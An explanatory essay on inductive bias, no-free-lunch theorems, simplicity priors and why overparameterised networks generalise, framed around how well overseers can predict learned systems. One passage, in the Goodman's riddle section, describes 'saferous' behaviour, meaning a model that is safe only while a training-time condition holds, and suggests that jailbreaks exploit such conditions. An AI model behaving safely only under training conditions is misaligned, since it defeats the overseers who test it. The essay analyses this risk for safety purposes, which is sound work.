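# Inductive bias, generalisation, and how predictable learned systems are to their overseers

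## What is inductive bias?

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another when both fit its training data. A learner is any procedure that takes in examples and returns a general rule. Both a program that fits a line to measurements and the training process behind a chatbot are learners. The rule has to cover cases beyond the finite set of examples. Many rules agree on the examples but disagree on those other cases, so something besides the examples must determine which rule the learner returns.

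The idea of inductive bias comes from machine learning. It matters for AI safety because overseers, who check and correct a system's behaviour, usually see only a limited sample of that behaviour. What the system does on all other inputs depends on how it generalised, and so on its inductive bias. If overseers knew the bias, they could perhaps anticipate how the system would behave on those inputs.

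Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe a learner that must work out which blocks are stable on a table. It is shown a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. These examples fit the rule that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, but they also fit the rule that cubes are stable and spheres are not. The two rules disagree about a small blue sphere, which the colour rule labels stable and the shape rule labels unstable. People know from experience that spheres roll, but the two examples don't favour either rule. A learner that describes blocks by size and colour first will return the colour rule, while one that can only describe shape will return the shape rule.

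The standard definition comes from *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980), which defines a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives a stricter, logical version, in which the inductive bias is a minimal set of assertions that, added to the training examples, lets one deduce every label the learner will give. For the second block learner, the assertion is roughly "shape alone decides stability". From that assertion and the example of the red sphere that rolled off, one can deduce the label of the blue sphere. The strict version shows that a bias amounts to a claim about the world, which may be false. This version is hard to apply to neural networks, since nobody knows how to write out the assertions that a network's training amounts to.

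### Restriction and preference

A learner can only return functions from some set, its hypothesis space. A restriction bias removes functions from that space. A preference bias, which some writers call a soft bias, ranks the functions in the space without removing any.

*The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates both with a program that predicts which articles a user will read. Its training examples cover 5 of the 16 possible combinations of article features. If the program may only return conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold, it has to predict that the user will skip an article that is about music and not about crime, although none of its examples is an article of that kind. If the user does read such an article, no conjunction fits all the examples, and the program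 has no candidates left.

A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a sequence of questions about the input, can represent any yes-or-no function of the features, so its hypothesis space is complete. Mitchell points out that ID3, the classic tree-building algorithm, still has a bias, approximately "prefer shortest tree". ID3 will build a longer tree if the data require it, whereas the conjunction learner fails when no conjunction fits the data. *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on learners that change their own biases, measures the strength of a preference by the number of training examples needed to overcome it.

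Polynomials show how a preference works numerically. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes a curve with many terms,

$$f(x,w) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j$$

and fits it by minimising the misfit to the data plus a penalty, $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. The penalty rises with the power of $x$. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient on $x^{10}$ costs 512 times as much as an equal coefficient on $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit will be a straight line, even though wilder curves pass through the same points. If the data bend, the higher terms come into use. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a plain 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with this penalty on three problems of differing complexity, and the penalised version did as well as or better than the others at every size of training set.

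Wilson concludes from this that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The argument is a good one if the goal is accuracy. An overseer might disagree, because a restriction bias lets them say that training will never produce certain functions, while a preference bias lets them say only what it would take for training to produce those functions.

Probability can describe both kinds of bias. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data are seen, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) identifies inductive bias, in Bayesian terms, with the assumptions made about the function before any observation. Suppose a learner gives the colour rule a prior probability of 0.9 and the shape rule 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability that hypothesis gives to the observed labels, then rescales the results to sum to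 1. Both hypotheses give the two observed labels probability 1, so their probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner will label the blue sphere "stable" purely because of its prior. If a blue sphere is then seen to roll off, the colour rule's probability falls to zero. A restriction bias corresponds to giving the excluded hypotheses a prior of exactly zero, which multiplication cannot raise.

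### New inputs, from the same source and from elsewhere

The share of training examples that a function gets wrong is its training error. What anyone actually cares about is the true error, the probability that the function gets a new input wrong. In the notation of Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of why deep learning generalises, the true error of a function $h$ is

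$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[h(X) \neq Y]$$

where $X$ is an input, $Y$ its correct label and $D$ the distribution that produces such pairs. The small $D$ carries a good deal of weight. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning succeeds, assumes that the training examples and the new inputs come independently from one and the same unknown distribution. Under that assumption the training error can be evidence about the true error. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution, and there the assumption fails.

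Suppose the block learner collects its examples in a workshop where every cube is blue and every sphere is red. The shape rule and the colour rule then both have a true error of zero. They would agree on a million more blocks from that workshop, so neither more training data nor more test data from there would distinguish them. A block from elsewhere, such as a blue sphere, would distinguish them, but the learner will have already settled on a rule by the time it sees one.

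### Two ways to be wrong

Even with a single source, a learner can go wrong in two quite different ways. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, split the true error of the function $h_S$, which a learner picks from its hypothesis space $H$ because it has the lowest training error on the sample $S$, into two parts:

$$L_D(h_S) = \epsilon_{app} + \epsilon_{est}, \qquad \epsilon_{app} = \min_{h \in H} L_D(h)$$

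The approximation error, $\epsilon_{app}$, is the error of the best function in the space. If the space does not contain the true function, which is called misspecification, even the best function in it may be wrong. The estimation error, $\epsilon_{est}$, is the learner's additional error, which arises because its sample did not identify the best function.

One of their exercises compares two algorithms for predicting heart attacks. The first looks for a rectangle in the plane of blood pressure and body-mass index, and predicts from whether a patient falls inside it. The second looks for a five-dimensional box that adds age, physical activity and income. If age matters to the outcome, even the best two-feature rectangle will misjudge some patients, and ten times as many records will not help, because every rectangle the algorithm can choose ignores age. The five-feature box can take account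 of age, but many such boxes will fit forty patient records about equally well, and they will disagree about the forty-first patient.

Shrinking the space therefore trades one error for the other. Removing functions can never lower the minimum in $\epsilon_{app}$, and raises it if the best function is removed. But it also leaves fewer bad functions that could match a small sample by luck. How much this helps depends on the amount of data. For a finite space that contains a perfect function, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, so going from a thousand functions to a million only about doubles the data needed.

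Sterkenburg and colleagues note that theorems bound the estimation error, but nothing comparable bounds the approximation error, which depends on what people know, or are willing to assume, about the task. They also stress that large neural networks are hard to fit into this account, because their hypothesis spaces are so rich that the classical guarantees become vacuous, yet the networks often generalise well. Both errors remain well defined for such networks, but the size of the hypothesis space no longer explains why the estimation error is small.

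### Where bias enters a modern system

A program that learns conjunctions has its bias in one place, where a reader of the code can find it, while a modern neural network's bias comes from at least six sources.

**Architecture** is the most familiar source of inductive bias. Convolution, a standard component of image networks, applies the same small filter at every position. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) pairs convolution with the property it assumes, equivariance, which means that when the input shifts, the output shifts with it.

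*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* lists a different assumption for attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models. The assumption is that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs.

Much smaller design choices matter too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained over 6,000 small language models with different activation functions, the simple curves a network applies to the numbers passing through it. Of two standard curves, GeLU did better on natural language and code, and ReLU on school mathematics. Tuning the curves to a dataset, using 128 numbers in all to describe them, improved learning on each of the seven datasets. However, most of the curves tuned to mathematics did worse on language than the standard ones. The models had only 40 to 120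 million parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would also benefit.

The **optimiser**, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training, is another source of inductive bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Starting from identical weights, networks trained with the optimiser Shampoo developed more compact internal representations than those trained with two common alternatives, and they forgot less of the earlier tasks. The experiment is tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues present it as close to a thought experiment, but it shows that the choice of optimiser affects what a network learns as well as how fast it learns.

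**Initialisation**, the choice of starting weights, is another source of inductive bias. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes a method that gives a transformer's attention a spatial pattern at the start without changing the architecture, but cautions that training may not preserve the pattern. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a finding that the size of the starting weights influences whether a transformer memorises its examples or learns a solution that generalises.

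**Data** can introduce a bias because people decide what goes into a training set, even though Mitchell's definition contrasts bias with consistency with the data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts manipulation of the training data among the ways to introduce a bias. For instance, a developer who adds a mirrored copy of every photograph builds in the assumption that left and right do not matter. **Pretraining**, an earlier round of training on other material, makes the distinction between data and bias even less clear. Its examples are data during pretraining, but afterwards they affect the model only through its weights, which bias what it learns next. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, by training models on structured material that is often not language before training them on text.

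The **objective**, or loss function, is the quantity a learner is trained to minimise. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls it the most salient example of a bias in how a learner searches. For example, if a learner has seen the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 and must predict the next one with a single value, minimising squared error gives the mean, 2, while minimising absolute error gives the median, 0.

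### Other meanings of "bias"

In everyday talk about AI, bias means prejudice, as when a hiring program marks women down. The term "inductive bias" doesn't imply prejudice. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a paper on the several meanings of "bias", describes inductive bias as the unavoidable kind, and it can be proved that no learner can do without it. The two can occur together, as when a program trained on past hiring decisions picks up a prejudice from them. Removing that prejudice means changing what the program learns, since inductive bias itself can't be removed.

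Statisticians use "bias" in yet another sense. The statistical bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many possible samples and the true value. A straight-line fit has a strong inductive bias whatever the data. Its statistical bias is zero if the true relationship is a line, but if the true relationship is $y = x^2$, the fit stays inaccurate however many points one collects.

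### What testing leaves open

An overseer in the workshop tests the trained block learner on 1,000 new blocks and finds no mistakes. This is evidence of a low error rate on such blocks, since a learner with a true error rate above 0.3% would pass the test less than one time in twenty. But the colour rule and the shape rule both pass, because the test covers only the workshop's kind of block. The learner's bias determines how it treats a blue sphere, so the overseer must either know the bias or think of testing a blue sphere.

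It is easy to think of the right test for the block learner, because there are only a few combinations of size, colour and shape to try. A language model accepts any text, so its tests cover a minute share of the possible inputs, and two training runs with equal scores may differ on the rest. Its bias also comes from all six sources at once. No one can determine that bias by reading the code, so overseers have to infer it from experiments on how such systems generalise.

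## Why can a learner with no bias not generalise?

A learner with no bias would treat all the functions that fit its examples as equally good. For any new input, equal numbers of those functions give each possible answer, so the learner has no reason to prefer one answer over another, however many examples it has seen. Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, and the simplest takes only counting to prove.

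### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs. A function assigns one of the $k$ outputs to each of the $n$ inputs, so there are $k^n$ functions. The learner sees the correct outputs for $m$ of the inputs. A function fits these observations if it gives the correct outputs on those $m$ inputs, whatever it gives on the other $n-m$, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit.

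Now take any input the learner has not seen, and any output for it. Fixing that output uses up one more choice, so exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions give it. This number is the same for every output, and each output's share of the fitting functions is

$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that no way of using the data avoids this problem. All $k^{n-m}$ fitting functions would have produced the same training data, so a learner that relies only on the data must make the same prediction for a given unseen input whichever function is the true one. That prediction will be right for $1/k$ of them.

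*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes a learner that must predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two possible values. There are eight kinds of bowl, and so $2^8 = 256$ functions that label each kind as tasty or not. Once the learner has been shown whether six of the kinds are tasty, four functions still fit. Whatever it predicts about the other two kinds, it will be right about both under one of those functions, right about only one under two of them, and wrong about both under the fourth.

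### An example with nineteen numbers

In the oatmeal case the four functions look equally plausible. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which one answer seems obviously better. The inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, so $n = k = 19$, and arithmetic wraps around, so that 19 counts as 0. The learner observes $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$. These observations fit $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers is the prediction of about 15 quintillion of them.

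Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$, which gives $f(0)=0$. But another function fits too:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

The product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ there. At $x=0$ the product is $-352$, which is 9 more than a multiple of 19, so $f_2(0)=9$.

A small class of functions has fewer members that could fit three points by luck, but this does not favour $f_1$ over $f_2$, because both belong to classes of the same size. Of the 130,321 polynomials here with terms up to $x^3$, only $19^2 = 361$ are straight lines like $f_1$, with the form $a_1x + a_0$, and only 361 have the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, as $f_2$ does. The second class looks rigged, because Ebtekar and colleagues took its first two terms from $f_2$, but the three observations do not show that the class of lines is more natural. A learner restricted to lines does well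 if the truth is $f_1$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and the reverse holds for a learner restricted to the other class. Nor is a low power of $x$ always a good sign. The step function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, yet low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

The rigged class is the class of lines with $x^3-4x^2$ added to every member. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves the standard measures of its capacity unchanged. For yes-or-no functions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The corresponding change to these functions is to reverse every member's answer on some fixed set of inputs. Members that gave different labels before still give different labels, so the class can produce as many labellings as before and its VC dimension is the same. Capacity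 measures therefore give a reason to use a small class, but no reason to choose one small class over another of the same capacity.

### Uniform priors and version spaces

We might try to remove a Bayesian learner's bias by giving it a uniform prior, which assigns each of the $k^n$ functions the same probability. Observations rule out some functions but leave the rest equally probable, so each output at an unseen input keeps its probability of $1/k$. In the example with nineteen numbers, this learner gives $f(0)=0$ a probability of 1/19 both at the start and after three observations, and would still do so after seeing $f(x)=x$ at all eighteen other inputs.

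Testing does not help this learner either. If a statistician randomly picks a function that fits the training data and tests it on five held-out inputs, it has about one chance in 2.5 million of passing. The statistician could keep drawing functions until one passed, but its outputs would still be random on the eleven inputs that were in neither the training data nor the test. Passing the test is evidence about other inputs only for someone who already thinks some functions are more likely than others.

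Mitchell's textbook reaches the same result through the version space, which is the set of all hypotheses that fit the training data. The learner takes a vote among these hypotheses on each new input. In the previous section, the program that predicts which articles a user will read had examples of 5 out of 16 kinds of article. If it could return any yes-or-no function, $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ functions would remain in its version space. These functions can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their answer about one unseen kind, such as music articles that are not about crime. One function in each pair votes yes and the other votes no, so the vote on those articles is 1,024 to 1,024. The same holds for the other ten unseen kinds. The program restricted to conjunctions did make a prediction about music articles that are not about crime, because the restriction had removed only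 one function from many of the pairs.

### What Wolpert's theorems add

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert, and Cullen Schaffer at about the same time, turned the counting result about functions into a claim about learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the claim with a learner that predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. An algorithm specifies a prediction for each of the seven possible records of past mornings, from no mornings to two, so there are $2^7 = 128$ algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This holds both for an algorithm that predicts more of the same and for one that always predicts a change.

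Wolpert's version also covers noisy labels, where the same input may have different outputs on different occasions, and allows some inputs to be more common than others. It measures error only on inputs outside the training set, since a learner could otherwise reduce its error by memorising. Every algorithm has the same expected error on these unseen inputs when averaged over all possible learning situations with equal weight. With two labels, that error is one half. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version for any number of labels $k$, in which the error is $(k-1)/k$, or 18/19 in the example with nineteen numbers.

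Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that scores best on held-out data. By his account, it has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that scores worst. He added that he was describing only what one can prove without assumptions about the target, not claiming that algorithms perform equally well in the real world.

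This result depends heavily on the equal weighting, but a weaker one holds without it. Any algorithm that takes only data as input, even a biased one, does badly on some task that another algorithm does well on. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of this for a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs. There is always a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter while another learner makes no errors.

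### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

Engineers usually justify a bias by its past success. For example, they use convolution on a new image task because it worked on earlier ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a bias chosen this way does not come from data alone, though it appears to.

A learner might face a series of problems, each of which eventually reveals a complete function from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs. If we number the $k^n$ possible functions, the series is itself a function from each position to the number of the function found there. Guessing the next problem from the earlier ones means predicting this larger function at an unseen input, so the counting argument applies again, with $k^n$ possible outputs in place of $k$. Whatever the earlier problems were, each function comes next in an equal share of the possible series that begin with them. A learner with no initial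 preference that had met $f(x)=x$ on nineteen numbers in a hundred successive problems would still give that function a probability of one in $19^{19}$, or about one in two septillion, of coming next.

In a toy model of evolution by Ebtekar and colleagues, selection does the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with the first population as the prior. They built the model because evolution seems to be a counterexample, having produced good learners from ancestors that presumably knew very little. In an infinite population, each creature's genes fix a function on the nineteen numbers. Every day all the creatures face one input $x$, and only those that answer $x$ survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one in nineteen of the survivors will answer correctly when they face a new input on the fourth day.

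If functions that simple mechanisms can compute were more common in the first population, survivors would beat chance on the fourth day whenever the target was also simple. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution started this way, because randomly assembled molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones. Experience can then refine the bias that physics provided, just as pretraining refines the bias that a language model's architecture and optimiser provide.

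David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic alone does not guarantee that patterns will continue, and that anyone who expects them to continue because they have done so before is assuming the conclusion. The meta-learning result makes his point about circularity exact for finite problems.

### The world is not uniformly random

The most common reply to Wolpert is that his average relies on a uniform prior, which doesn't describe the real world. Assuming that prior means assuming that nothing can be learned. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people who have seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years. Under a uniform prior over possible skies, tomorrow's sky is still as likely to be green as blue.

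Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) quantify this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. A million ones in a row have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have none much shorter than the record itself. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. So if labels came from a uniform distribution, almost no dataset's labels would be compressible.

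Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. If a network gives the correct label a probability $p$, a suitable code can store that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a network that predicts well needs few bits for the whole list. Even counting the bits needed to store the network itself, they compressed the labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below their original length. Uniformly random labels could almost never be compressed this much. They also prove that on random labels a model that can be described in $K$ bits can beat guessing by at most about $K/n$ bits per example, where $n$ is the number of examples, so it can hardly beat guessing on a large dataset.

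This is good evidence that the problems people care about are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. It explains why some algorithms work better than others in practice, which Wolpert accepted. A learner still needs a bias, because it can exploit the structure in real data only if it prefers functions with that structure. The evidence also doesn't justify that preference without prior assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data have low complexity, but reply that any argument from past datasets to future ones is subject to the meta-learning result.

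Wolpert answered critics of the uniform average by arguing that, although a non-uniform prior may favour algorithm A, just as many priors favour algorithm B. Whoever uses A must therefore show that the true prior is one that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting priors in this way gives each one equal weight, which repeats the disputed assumption, this time about priors. They also see no reason to suppose that any distribution, uniform or not, governs which learning problems arise, and they put the burden of proof on Wolpert. Their criticism of the claim of equivalence seems right to me, but it doesn't affect the weaker theorem that every learner fails somewhere another succeeds.

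How much does a preference for simple functions buy? Lattimore and Hutter first prove that if simpler problems are more probable, some algorithm beats guessing, though their proof covers only the case where the learner has seen all but a fixed number of inputs. They call the result "extremely weak". They get further with a learner that always returns the simplest function that fits. If the training inputs are a random selection, its share of mistakes on the rest is at most roughly

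$$\frac{2K}{\theta n}$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the true function in bits, $n$ the number of inputs and $\theta$ the fraction of them in the training set. For a function of 5,000 bits, ten million inputs and a tenth of them in training, that is about 1%.

The random selection of training data is essential. Lattimore and Hutter label each of the sixteen four-bit strings with its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 sees only the label 0. The simplest function that fits gives 0 for every string, so it is wrong about all eight remaining strings. The learner fails even though the true function and its guess are both very simple, because it was trained on one half of the inputs and tested on the other.

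### Algorithms that take the bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald have a different reply to Wolpert's theorems, in which a learning algorithm is a procedure that takes data and returns a function. They point out that many standard algorithms also need a model, which the user chooses and which contains the bias. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a dataset and a class of functions, and returns the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the data. Without a class it returns nothing, so it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm on its own suits the world.

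One can still ask whether it makes good use of the class. For a finite class $F$ and $n$ examples drawn independently from one source, the expected error of the function it returns exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

With 361 functions and 1,000 examples, that is about 5 percentage points. The reverse algorithm, which returns the function with the most errors on the data, approaches the worst function in the class at the same rate. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the algorithms it chooses between, and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst of them. So, given a model, there are good reasons to prefer the standard methods to their opposites.

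The guarantee depends only on the size of the class. In the example with nineteen numbers, it is exactly as strong for the class built around $f_2$ as for the class of lines, so we need some other reason to choose between them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that no single assumption has to support them all. A doctor who predicts a patient's recovery relies on assumptions about the disease, and can defend them without defending the general claim that nature is uniform. Each defence rests on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to end that regress.

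Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply also suits some learners better than others. Someone who fits a straight line has stated a model, and others can dispute it. They concede that in deep learning the distinction between method and model is contentious, and that it is no longer clear that the user's choice of a well-defined model is what needs defending. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the examples.

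### Solomonoff induction

If every learner needs a bias, one might look for the least parochial one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every possible program and favours the short ones. It gives a sequence of bits $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing $p$ by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next bit, the learner compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. After a thousand ones it strongly expects another, because a program that prints ones for ever is shorter than one that must also specify where to stop.

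The guarantee takes one line to derive. $M$ is a weighted sum over predictors, so if a predictor $\nu$ has weight $w$ in it, then $M(x) \geq w\,\nu(x)$ for every sequence $x$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} \leq \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

The left-hand side is the extra loss of Solomonoff's learner compared with another predictor. Loss is higher when a predictor gave less probability to what happened. If the other predictor has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits in total. Over a sequence of a million bits, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

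No computer can carry out this procedure, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever produce more output. The guarantee also fails if performance is measured by counting mistakes. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for any such strategy there is a contrived sequence on which it gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

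A more basic difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language. Switching from one universal computer to another changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for very long sequences, but with only three observations it can determine which function counts as simplest. In a language where a single symbol stands for $f_2$ and $f_1$ takes a page to write, the simplest function that fits gives $f(0)=9$. Any prior is a preference for simplicity in some language, since one can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

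Ebtekar and colleagues answer by treating simplicity as relative rather than absolute. They measure the length of a program for someone who already has a particular stock of information, such as a computer's files and the internet. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for a reader who owns a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it. They prove that a rival can substantially outperform a Solomonoff learner equipped with this stock only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the stock lacks. They also prove that no short program can create such information. Before the three observations, anyone could have written a program that would settle on $f_1$, but a program that would settle on $f_2$ would already have had to contain the equivalent of those observations.

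This gives a reason to guess $f_1$, though a weaker one than Hume asked for. Ebtekar and colleagues say that their learner may predict badly, and that they can show only that no available method would do much better. Two people with different information may also rank the same functions differently.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem of language in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. If we extend the green pattern, we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, but if we extend the grue pattern, we expect them to be blue.

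Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green", as grue for things examined before the date and bleen for other things. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this to show that even someone who knew for certain that induction works would not yet know which pattern to extend. Goodman's own solution was to prefer the words that people have long used to make predictions, but this appeals to past practice, and the meta-learning result applies to past practice too.

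Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety by defining the word "saferous". Let $E$ be any condition that holds throughout a system's training and stops holding once people use it. A saferous response is one that is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training data fit both descriptions. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to break its rules, work by introducing such a condition. Developers can add training examples in which a particular $E$ fails, but other such conditions will remain as long as some inputs are missing from training. When one of those conditions fails, the network's behaviour depends on whether "safe" or "saferous" is the simpler rule for it.

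## How do networks that can fit anything still generalise?

Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so their hypothesis space excludes very little. They generalise because their architecture and training make some of the functions that fit the data far more likely than others. Researchers usually describe the favoured functions as simple. They disagree about how much the optimiser contributes, and about whether calling the functions simple explains anything.

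### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several well-known networks on standard image data after replacing the training labels with random ones. The networks fit the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels they had trained on were unrelated to the images. But networks of the same design and size, trained in the same way on the real labels, did well on new images.

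According to classical theory, training error will be close to true error when the hypothesis space is small. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label results rule out defending this theory by supposing that the optimiser only ever reaches a small part of the space. If the functions it could reach formed a small class, training error would have to be close to true error on random labels too. With ten equally likely random labels, any network has a true error of 90%, so the training error should have been high, but it was close to zero.

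Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common techniques for discouraging overfitting: penalising large weights, disabling random parts of the network during training, and adding altered copies of the training images. The networks did only slightly worse on real images without any of these techniques, and most networks could still fit random labels when the techniques were on.

### A flexible space with a soft preference

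Wilson argues that none of this needs a new theory. A network's hypothesis space contains functions that memorise noise as well as functions that capture structure, and a soft preference determines which is chosen when both fit. The penalised polynomial from the first section behaves the same way. Wilson fitted a 150th-order version to data with a pattern and got a reasonable curve, because the lightly penalised low-order terms could fit most of the pattern. When he gave it pure noise, those terms were not enough, so the fit also used the heavily penalised high-order terms and the curve passed through every point. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that places a prior directly on functions, also reproduces a version of the label experiment. It fits partly randomised labels perfectly, and its accuracy on new images declines gradually as the share of random labels rises.

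The same idea may explain why adding parameters often helps. In a pattern called double descent, a network's error on new inputs tends to fall as the network grows, rise as it becomes just large enough to fit the training data, then fall again. On Wilson's account, once many parameter settings fit perfectly, the training loss no longer distinguishes them, so the soft preference determines the choice. Larger networks also have more "flat" solutions, whose weights can change somewhat without raising the loss. If a weight works anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4, one digit is enough to store it, while a weight that works only at 0.34172 needs five. Flat solutions therefore compress well, and Wilson cites evidence that larger networks, once trained, can take less memory to store than smaller ones, though he considers the reason an open question. Flatness is an imperfect guide, because rescaling a network's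 weights can make the same function look flatter or sharper.

### A bound that depends on the prior

Wilson makes the argument precise with a bound for countable hypothesis spaces, meaning those whose functions one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The networks that a computer can store form such a space, because each is a finite string of bits. Choose a prior $P$ before seeing the data, and suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in the space satisfies

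$$L_D(h) \leq L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $L_D(h)$ is the true error, $L_S(h)$ the training error and $n$ the number of training examples.

The proof starts with a single function chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. A learner chooses its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all functions at once. We therefore allow each function $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the square root above. The prior weights sum to at most 1, so the failure probabilities sum to at most $\delta$.

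With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the two logarithms for a function with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ are about 69.3 and 3.0, and the gap is $\sqrt{72.3/20{,}000}$, or about 0.06. If that function makes no training errors, its true error is at most about 6%. For a function with a weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$, the gap is about 0.59, which is nearly useless, since choosing between two labels by tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5.

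The formula does not include the size of the hypothesis space. If we give $N$ functions equal weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $\ln N$, which is the classical dependence on size. With unequal weights, we can add any number of functions to the space and barely change the formula's value for the favoured ones, provided the added functions have a small total weight.

One can apply the bound to a real network by using a prior that favours short descriptions, so that a network's prior weight is roughly $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the size of its compressed file in bits. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a closely related bound to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The formula above would give the same figure for a network that made no errors on the 50,000 training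 images and compressed to about 4,000 bits. The uncompressed weights of a network with millions of parameters take up tens of millions of bits.

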